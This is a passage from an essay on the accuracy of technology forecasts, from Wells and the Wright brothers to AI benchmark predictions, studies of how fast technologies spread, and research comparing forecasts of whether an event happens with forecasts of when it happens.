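Ignoring early warnings can be a mistake too. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), regrets an article he wrote for Vox in 2015 after a conference where many people were worried about AI. He had feared that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong not to take the technology seriously.

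By his own account, missed dates had little to do with his mistake. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be responding to it, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He might not have been persuaded even if every predicted date had been right.

Matthews now trusts the same community much more, partly because Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. Matthews isn't a neutral judge, since he works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long been interested in AI risk. Accurate forecasts one year ahead are also limited evidence about dates decades away. He still doubts predictions of 30% annual economic growth, but he no longer dismisses them outright.

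## When have predicted dates been too late?

Dostert, Simon and Walker all promised machines by dates that proved too early. Other forecasters have said a machine was decades or even a century away shortly before somebody built it. The English novelist H. G. Wells predicted dates for flight and atomic energy, and later tried to explain why his predictions were so often too late.

### Wells and the aeroplane

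In *Anticipations* (1901), a book of forecasts for the new century, Wells wrote that long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950", an aeroplane would have flown and come home safely. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, two years after the book appeared. The forecast counts as a hit under the scoring rule because Wells gave only a latest date, but a reader who planned around 1950 would have allowed 49 years.

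H. G. Wells was wrong about the uses of flight. He doubted that it would ever seriously change transport, partly because people get giddy. He was also wrong about submarines, which he could imagine only suffocating their crews and sinking. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning.

The book as a whole has a good reputation. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, found about 80% of the book's predictions at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". But a prediction can be at least partly right even if its date is off by decades.

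One reason Wells gave for his caution was a Cambridge mathematician's paper that had "greatly discouraged" him, as he recalled in a 1912 essay reproduced in HackerNoon's *My First Flight*. The paper was supposed to prove that a flying machine would pitch more and more steeply until it fell. When he wrote the essay, Wells had just flown in a seaplane and found it as steady as a car on asphalt.

In a 1921 preface, Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet" and put this down partly to a wish not to shock sceptical readers. He thought the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years ahead of his forecast. This understated his error, since *Anticipations* sets its imagined air battle in 1950 and Italian airmen were dropping bombs on Libya in 1911.

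### Wells and atomic energy

The preface belongs to *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), a novel with much more exact dates. In it, a chemist releases the energy of the atom in 1933 by making bismuth radioactive. Engineers need another twenty years to build an atomic engine, which first replaces steam in power stations. Mass unemployment and a financial crash follow, and then a war with atomic bombs, which the preface dates to 1956.

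The ratios below compare the actual wait with the predicted one, both counted from 1914.

| In the novel | Wells's date | Nearest real event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist makes an element radioactive | 1933 | Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie do so, 1934 | 1.05 |
| The same experiment releases useful energy | 1933 | Discovery of nuclear fission, 1938 | 1.3 |
| Atomic engine generates electricity | 1953 | American test reactor lights four bulbs, 1951; Soviet reactor supplies a grid, 1954 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
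| Atomic war | 1956 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 0.74 |

The match for 1933 was luck, even though the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the novel a year earlier, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same year. Wells took his science from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, which explained how much energy atoms contain but not how to release it. Wells wrote in the novel's preface that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might not be too late a date for atomic energy. The novel's figures are also careless. Wells describes the time from the first detection of radioactivity to 1933 as little more than a quarter of a century, but it was 37 years. He has France making 30,000 atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before the first atomic engine.

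The date for the engine was close because two errors cancelled out. Fission came five years after Wells's discovery date, but engineers then needed 13 to 16 years to get electricity from it, not the twenty he predicted. Wells had based the twenty years on radio, claiming that people had demonstrated radio waves for that long before Marconi made them useful. The true figure was nearer ten. He was also far too optimistic about how soon atomic engines would be widely used. In the novel, atomic cars replace alcohol-driven ones within three years, but nobody has ever sold an atomic car.

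Wells's date for the bomb was 11 years too late, and he got the order wrong. In his novel, private companies develop the engine first, for profit, but the American government wanted the bomb first because it was at war and feared that Germany might build one. It spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people, and bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, whereas Wells had allowed 23 years between the discovery and the war in his novel.

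### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

People claimed that human flight was possible long before anyone predicted a date for it. *Great Aviation Quotes* quotes the clergyman John Wilkins, who said in 1640 that a "flying Chariot" was possible. He argued that size would be no obstacle if the driving power was in proportion, because a great ship floats as well as a small cork. It took another two and a half centuries for anyone to build an engine with enough power for its weight.

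In August 1901 Wilbur Wright went home from his gliding experiments in North Carolina and told his brother Orville that flight was a long way off. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur confessed to having said that "man would not fly for fifty years", and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Fred Kelly's biography, which Orville authorised, gives the figure as a thousand years, but it was published in 1943, long after Wilbur's death. Neither account was recorded at the time, but Wilbur's is the better evidence because it is his own and dates from seven years after the event.

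In August 1901, Wilbur Wright predicted that people would not fly for fifty years. He was flying two years later. He knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, but he was judging it by a bad summer, in which that year's glider had produced only about a third of the lift he expected from published tables. In the autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, tested up to 200 model wings, and had the figures they needed by Christmas. They used these measurements to design a glider that flew well in 1902, and the next year their mechanic built them an engine in six weeks.

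Outsiders knew even less. In October 1903 an aeroplane built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. A *New York Times* editorial on 9 October suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days later. The figure was a joke, so a ratio would mean little, but the writer had mistaken the most famous project for the most advanced one. Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, while the Wrights paid for their own work on a remote beach and told few people about it.

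### Go

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 30 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means examining nearly 4 billion sequences instead of 810,000. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

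By 2014 the best Go programs could beat professionals who gave them a start of several stones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, told *Wired* that a win on equal terms was "maybe ten years" away, though he said he did not like making predictions. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016, about two years after Coulom's prediction, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

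Programmers had lacked a good way to judge who was winning in the middle of a game. Earlier programs, including Coulom's, played a position out to the end many times, partly at random, and counted the wins. AlphaGo added one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the winner. Such networks had proved powerful at image recognition in 2012, and Google had the money and computers to train them for Go.

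DeepMind also kept Fan Hui's defeat secret from all but a small group until January 2016. Even then, Lee Sedol judged AlphaGo by its October games and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but the program had improved a great deal in the five months between the matches.

### Are late forecasts just bad luck?

Some forecasts that look foolish afterwards may have been reasonable. Suppose a machine needs one more idea, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody has it. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years. It is still 50 years after a decade without success, and it is 50 years on the morning of the discovery. An honest forecaster would therefore say "fifty years" every year, including the last. The chance that the machine arrives within two years of any such forecast is

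1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

A miss that large is unlikely but not astonishing, and people are most likely to remember the forecast it happened to. Nobody collects the predictions of "fifty years" that were followed by forty uneventful ones. The stories about Wilbur Wright and Go show that well-informed people can predict dates that are much too late, but they are useless for estimating how often this happens. Estimating that requires a list of questions fixed before anyone knows the answers, and several such lists now exist for AI.

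### Lists of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely several AI milestones were. One was a gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

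An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so this miss alone could have been bad luck. But the tournament covered three other AI tests, and across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than there was, though the experts were closer.

A larger set of questions gives a more mixed result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each forecast assigned probabilities across a range of possible values, so Prieto could check where in the range the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should be spread evenly from the bottom of their ranges to the top, and over all 69 questions they were.

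That average combined two opposite errors. Forecasters expected too little progress on *benchmarks*, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warns against reading much into the second error, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulation, and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. Overall, the forecasts were not very good. About 70% beat a guess that treated every value in the range as equally likely, but their average score was well below the site's usual one.

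The research group Epoch AI reviewed a later survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had only a few years' experience in the field, if that. They were not a sceptical group, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
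| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but some forecasters had information that others lacked. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. OpenAI's staff knew about this progress before the announcement, but anyone extending the public trend on the survey's first day could not have known about it.

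Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

Some forecasters thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores that suggested their models could carry out attacks. Similar reasoning may have contributed to another miss. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" by the end of the year, and it did.

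### AI milestones that came late

For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the forecast was too high, at 88% against a result of 80.9%. Forecasters had argued that scores climb fast once they reach the middle of the range, and that companies were training their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty questions could explain it. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 makes that explanation more plausible. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that reject correct answers, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that wrote only correct code might therefore score about 84%, so 88% may have been a poor target for measuring the models' ability.

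Self-driving cars are a clearer case. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that his company would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. He had allowed about a year and a half, but Tesla didn't open its first small robotaxi service until June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with an employee supervising in each car. A model only has to get enough answers right to reach a benchmark score, while a taxi company also has to deal with rare and dangerous situations, satisfy regulators and pay for accidents.

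## How long do inventions take to spread, and is the wait getting shorter?

Self-driving taxis that already operate in one city may still be decades from being the usual way to travel. Economists and marketing researchers have measured how long dozens of earlier inventions took to reach ordinary use. Their averages range from six years to more than fifty, largely because they choose different events as the start and end of the spread. Several also report that newer inventions spread faster, but part of that trend may come from how they chose and observed their cases.

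### What researchers have measured

The broadest studies follow technologies across countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers two centuries of inventions, from steamships to the internet. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends that approach to newer technologies such as solar power and mobile networks.

Other researchers focused on commercialisation. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009), in *Innovations' Origins*, followed radical innovations from the first concept to mass sales. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, measured the time from a laboratory prototype to the point when use reached 20% of its peak. *Will It Ever Fly*, a study of consumer durables, started only when a product went on sale.

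| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | A country starts to adopt | 45 years (mean) |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention or public launch | A country starts to adopt | 41 years (mean) |
| Golder and colleagues | 29 radical innovations | Concept | Mass market | At least 50 years (mean) |
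| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | 32 years (median) |
| *Will It Ever Fly* | Recent consumer durables | Product on sale | Sales take off | 6 years (mean) |

Comin and Hobijn had no record of when each country began to use each technology, so they inferred the year from later growth. In their model, use grows fastest just after adoption. Part of the growth rate is proportional to

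1 ÷ (t − T)

where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. That part is ten times as large 5 years after adoption as it is 50 years after, so a country whose steamship fleet is still growing steeply probably started late. In a draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) dated the invention of the steamship to 1788 and its adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The American lag is 25 years and the Nigerian one 171. An average over so many countries mostly measures how long inventions take to cross borders, and says little about the wait in the country that gets them first.

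Golder and colleagues found that 76% of the firms that first commercialised an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. They also found that a stage of development took longer when different firms led at its start and end.

The shortest wait in the table begins after most of the uncertainty has gone. *Will It Ever Fly* reports a model that could predict, when a product was introduced, the year it would take off, with an expected average error of 1.9 years. Nobody could have predicted the take-off of video calling that accurately from its 1930 demonstration.

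Researchers disagree about what makes sales take off. Sales of many products in *Will It Ever Fly* took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argued instead that early versions are primitive, and that sales rise when new firms enter and improve them. In the 30 markets they studied, from sewing machines to CD players, the number of firms rose before sales surged. Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *What Causes Markets To Take Off*, that price was "unimportant". The order of events doesn't prove this, because firms may enter a market when they see that falling prices are about to create customers.

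### One technology, several waits

Four technologies appear in both of the studies that ran into the 2010s, which shows how much the choice of clock matters.

| Technology | Fink and colleagues: start, mean lag | Gross and colleagues: start, wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1885, 39 years | 1885, 69 years |
| Wind power | 1978, 23 years | 1957, 40 years |
| Solar power | 1954, 56 years | 1954, 55 years |
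| Mobile phone | 1973, 14 years | 1970, 29 years |

Both studies start counting from the same year for the car, but Fink and colleagues stop when a country begins to adopt cars, while Gross and colleagues stop in 1954, when Americans had a fifth as many vehicles as in 2014. For wind power, the starting dates are 21 years apart, more than the 17-year difference between the results. The solar figures agree only by coincidence, since one is an average over 35 countries and the other is for Germany.

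People who argue that energy transitions are fast and people who argue that they are slow can cite the same case, because they can start counting from different dates. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take* summarises a paper with ten examples of energy transitions that took between 1 and 16 years, including France's move to nuclear electricity in about a decade. Gross and colleagues put French nuclear power at 39 years because they count from 1941, long before France had a commercial reactor. A government choosing among existing power stations needs the shorter figure, but someone asking in 1941 when nuclear electricity would matter needed the longer one.

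Neural networks have an even wider range. In August 2024, about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures or other material on request. The wait until then depends on the starting point:

| Clock starts | Wait until August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rosenblatt announces the perceptron, 1958 | 66 years |
| A neural network wins the ImageNet contest, 2012 | 12 years |
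| Google researchers introduce the transformer, 2017 | 7 years |
| OpenAI starts selling ChatGPT subscriptions, February 2023 | 1½ years |

The last row would not have helped Rosenblatt's readers in 1958, because it shows how quickly people take up a finished product that they can use on a phone or computer they already own.

### Are the lags really shrinking?

Fink and colleagues fitted a curve to their estimates, which gives

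ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

By this formula, a country typically waits about 78 years for a technology invented in 1820, 32 years for one invented in 1900 and 11 years for one invented in 2000. The lag halves for every 62 years later that a technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags had been falling throughout the two centuries they studied, long before digital technology.

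A trend like this can appear even if nothing has changed. A technology invented in 2000 and observed in 2025 can only show a lag of 25 years or less, because any slower technology has not arrived yet and so has no lag to record. Suppose that inventors always produce five technologies at a time, and that these always take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years to spread. A researcher looking back from 2025 would find:

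| Invented | Lags already visible | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 years |
| 1990 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 years |
| 2000 | 10, 20 | 15 years |
| 2010 | 10 | 10 years |

The average seems to fall by two-thirds, although the true average is always 30 years. A fairer test would take all the inventions from each period, including those that haven't spread, and measure the share that spread within, say, 15 years. In this example, that share would be one in five for every period.

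Gross and colleagues point out a related problem with their own measure. They stop counting at 20% of peak use, but for a product that is still growing they have to treat current use as the peak. If a product launched in 2000 gains a million users a year, a researcher in 2010 sees 10 million users and finds that it took two years to reach 20% of that number. A researcher in 2050 sees 50 million and finds that it took ten. They also give LED lights a wait of 24 years, although these made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the threshold. The 24 years is therefore a minimum, and it makes a recent product seem to have spread faster than it did.

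The choice of cases also matters. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, and Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Recent technologies can get onto such a list only by succeeding quickly, whereas older ones have had more time.

Some of the acceleration is real despite these objections. Researchers have had about a century or more to observe every technology invented by 1903, so the cut-off can't explain much of the difference between them. Within that group, the average lag falls from 119 years for steam and motor ships to about 75 for railways, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger aircraft. The decline is large but uneven, since tractors took 65 years.

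Much of the fall in adoption lags came from poorer countries taking up inventions sooner. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 1.2% shorter in developing economies but only 0.7% shorter in advanced ones. At the slower rate, lags would take about a century to halve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito similarly found, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. These results are good evidence that inventions spread faster than they used to, but weaker evidence that inventors turn ideas into products any sooner.

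Fink and colleagues estimate that lags fell by 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990, about six times the earlier rate. This is the most dramatic finding, but also the least secure. Their only technologies from that period are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of mobile network. They measure the lag for each from its public launch, but the lag for solar power from a laboratory cell. The mobile data also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Nearly four-fifths of the 2G estimates were too implausible or imprecise to keep. The abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies after 2000, but the detailed results show 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G, the only two technologies in that group.

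A technology can also arrive in a country without people using it much. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2014) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted 25 major technologies, but falling further behind in how heavily they eventually used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

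### The electric motor

Even in the richest countries, decades may pass between buying a machine and getting the full benefit from it. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

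A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine, and the shafts and belts kept turning even when few machines were in use. At first, many owners who bought electric motors put one in place of the steam engine and left the rest of the factory unchanged. They saved some fuel, but their employees worked much as before.

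The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. This allowed several other changes:

- Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft.
- Builders no longer had to make walls and ceilings strong enough to carry heavy shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey factories.
- Workers could stop one machine for repair without stopping the others.

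Few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked, so many of these changes had to wait for new factories. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers needed experience with the new layouts. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was then about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David's statistical comparison associated about half of that increase with the spread of motors that drove individual machines. Other changes after the First World War may have contributed to both the spread of motors and the faster growth, so the comparison doesn't measure the motors' effect precisely.

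An observer in 1900 could have seen electric motors working and reasonably concluded that they would transform factories, but the change didn't appear in productivity figures until about twenty years later.

### How widely people use generative AI

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that 40% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in August 2024. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they compared this with the adoption of earlier technologies, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. About 20% of people had used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20% had used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one. They later revised their AI figure for August 2024 to 45%, and found 55% a year later.

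The number of ChatGPT users has grown faster. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. ChatGPT also spread quickly between countries. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for over 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI services at launch but only about 25% a month later. They also report that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users by mid-2023, equivalent to 12.5% of the world's workforce, though many of those users were students or people asking questions at home.

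Companies appear to be adopting AI much more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services was 3.7% in September 2023, 5.4% in February 2024 and just under 10% in August 2025. The share then jumped to about 18%, mostly because the Bureau widened the question to cover AI use in any business function.

The surveys of people and businesses can both be right, because an employee can ask a chatbot to improve an email without the company having adopted AI, and the Census Bureau counts a shop with three staff the same as a bank with thousands. Someone who tries ChatGPT once in a week also counts as a weekly user, so hours are a better measure of how much people use AI at work. Bick and his colleagues first estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all American working hours in 2024. In a later series, the share of working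 hours spent using it rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. Use grew rapidly from a low level, but these figures don't show whether anyone had reorganised a job around AI. Many users may have added it to their old way of working, like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine and kept the belts.

### Will AI spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, getting individuals to try them, and reorganising work. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, for three main reasons.

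1. *Reliability.* A model that does well on a test may fail too often in real use. Their examples include a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.
2. *Safety.* The more harm a mistake can do, the more testing and regulation a system must pass before people let it act.
3. *Organisation.* Companies have to change jobs, procedures and responsibilities, as factory owners had to change their buildings.

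They don't accept the 40% figure as proof of unusually fast diffusion, because the share of working hours was so small. They also note that a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, while an early personal computer was expensive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepted that the chatbots of the time needed a lot of work to fit into a business. But he expected later systems to behave like a remote employee, who can join a company, read its documents, use its software and take on tasks. If he is right, the electric motor is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, because companies already know how to give work to an employee and would have much less to redesign than factories did.

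Past technologies give him limited support. Gross and colleagues found a median wait of 27 years for replacement products, which can use existing infrastructure and habits, and 35.5 years for entirely new ones. The comparison covers just nine products, and two of the four new ones took less than 30 years. Energy researchers who reviewed fast transitions in the literature likewise concluded that most involved a substitute for something people already used, a technology already proven elsewhere, or an obvious benefit to the buyer. An AI worker might meet all these conditions in an office, but less easily in a hospital or on a road, where someone must answer for an accident even if the system fits in well.

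The disagreement is also partly about different stages, invention and adoption. The company that builds an AI system can use it for its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals, insurers or regulators. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect widespread use long after a working demonstration, but a much weaker reason to expect the demonstration itself to come late. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think slow adoption would hold back invention too, because AI systems will need experience of real work to become good at it. That is plausible for driving, where rare events matter and mistakes kill people, but less so for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

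## Do forecasters do better at whether than at when?

Few people retell forecasts of machines that never appeared, so most of the machines in the earlier sections are ones that engineers eventually built. This makes the people who foresaw them look better at "whether" than at "when", because a forecast that an existing machine was possible can be wrong only about its date.

Suppose 100 forecasters each describe a machine and predict when it will be built. Engineers build 50 of the machines, 10 of them on time. A historian who studies only those 50 will find that the forecasters were right about whether the machine would be built 100% of the time and right about when 20% of the time. Across all 100 forecasts, the figures are 50% and 10%.

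A fair test needs a full list of forecasts, fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers then have to score each forecast twice, once for whether the event happened and once for how close it came to the predicted date. Few have done this. Most check only whether a forecast had come true by its deadline, which mixes the two questions.

### Two scores for one forecast

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) compared forecasting methods and found that experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate overall. Fye concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting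 Technology* (2026), the original collection had 310 verified forecasts. A 2012 extension raised the total to 1,055, and numerical trends again did better than opinion.

This result compares experts with other methods, so it doesn't show that experts were better at "whether" than at "when". People often mean something close to this result when they say that experts know what is coming but not when.

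Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same approach to forecasts of ten years or more. They came from 16 documents, including a 1964 survey of experts by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and managed to verify 435, using two main scores:

- *Realization* means that the event had happened by the time the team checked.
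- *Success* means that it happened within 30% of the predicted wait on either side of the predicted date.

A forecast succeeds if the actual wait is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. The rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. In 1914 Wells set his atomic war in 1956, 42 years ahead, so he would be allowed an error of almost 13 years and his date would count as a success, even though the real bombs fell in 1945.

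A forecast that something will happen is right about "when" only if the event happens near the predicted date, which also makes it right about "whether". Such forecasts therefore can't score lower on "whether" than on "when", and some of the gap between the two scores comes from how they are defined.

Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than uninformed guesses, and that trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Mullins also found, as Fye had, that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. In the famous cases, by contrast, the forecast dates are mostly too early. But an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare, so these results leave out the forecasts that are most overdue.

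Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, found other faults in the scoring. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three tracking stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the team marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years, although it seems to have described 1985 correctly. Some forecasts that an event would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not become important by 2000, received a timing error of zero. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

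The 1964 forecasts about data storage and weather discussed earlier came from the RAND survey. Their vague wording makes them hard to score as right or wrong.

### Experiments on "if" and "when"

The RAND survey was an early *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a 1984 study by Parenté and colleagues found that panels' predictions of when an event would occur became more accurate over the rounds, but their predictions of whether it would occur did not.

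The dates were the part that improved, but this doesn't necessarily reverse the usual pattern, because a panel could start out much worse at dates, improve, and still be worse at them. The summaries also may not have caused the improvement. Rowe and Wright cite the same experiments among those suggesting that such feedback was no better than asking people again, and perhaps worse.

A later study by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté tested, over thirty years, forecasts of whether developments would happen. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes its design. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, assuming the developments were independent. This is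 modest evidence of skill at predicting whether something will happen, but the result includes no dates for comparison.

### What larger collections found

Other researchers have scored long lists of forecasts against a deadline. The scores vary widely, partly because the rules do.

| Collection | Years ahead | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye, long-term forecasts | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
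| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 33 | Judges' average rating is "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 or more | Scorers call it correct, leaving out unclear cases | 32% to 47% |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 30 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Military technology, 1990s | 20 to 30 | Available somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Eight experts recruited by the researcher Richard Albright later rated each one from 1 ("bingo") to 5 ("what were they thinking?"), with 2 for "okay" and 3 for "not yet". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating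 was 2 or lower. A forecast that seven experts rated "okay" and one rated "not yet" would therefore miss the cutoff, with an average of 2.125.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's "not yet" grade could have separated late technologies from impossible ones, but both fall outside the 45% counted as correct. Scoring the list again now would show how many of the misses were only late.

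Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their first list. They considered the less likely innovations on a second list even bets, "give or take a factor of five", or chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the first list at least 83% likely, and so were hugely overconfident. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, draws a milder lesson from the same figures. He thinks past forecasters often got 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that their main mistake was sounding so sure of them.

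Forecast accuracy varies widely by subject. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but fewer than about half were in every other field. He thought this was because steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes an older collection by George Wise, in which the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best field. A list's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many of its entries concern computers.

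The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti studied show the same split. They took 81 statements from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess their accuracy. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection.

Kott and Perconti contrast their overall 76% with the 14% from Fye's study, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose that someone in 1995 forecasts a weapon for 2020 and an army has it in 2003. Kott and Perconti would count this as a hit because the weapon is available by 2020, but it is a miss under Fye's 30% rule because the weapon had to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

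Their scores also rise as the test becomes looser. The average score was 76%, but 81% of the statements were at least half right. By their own count, 89% concerned an area that had advanced and was still attracting research money. This last measure is the closest to a test of "whether" without a deadline, but a weak one, because people can fund research for decades without getting a working machine.

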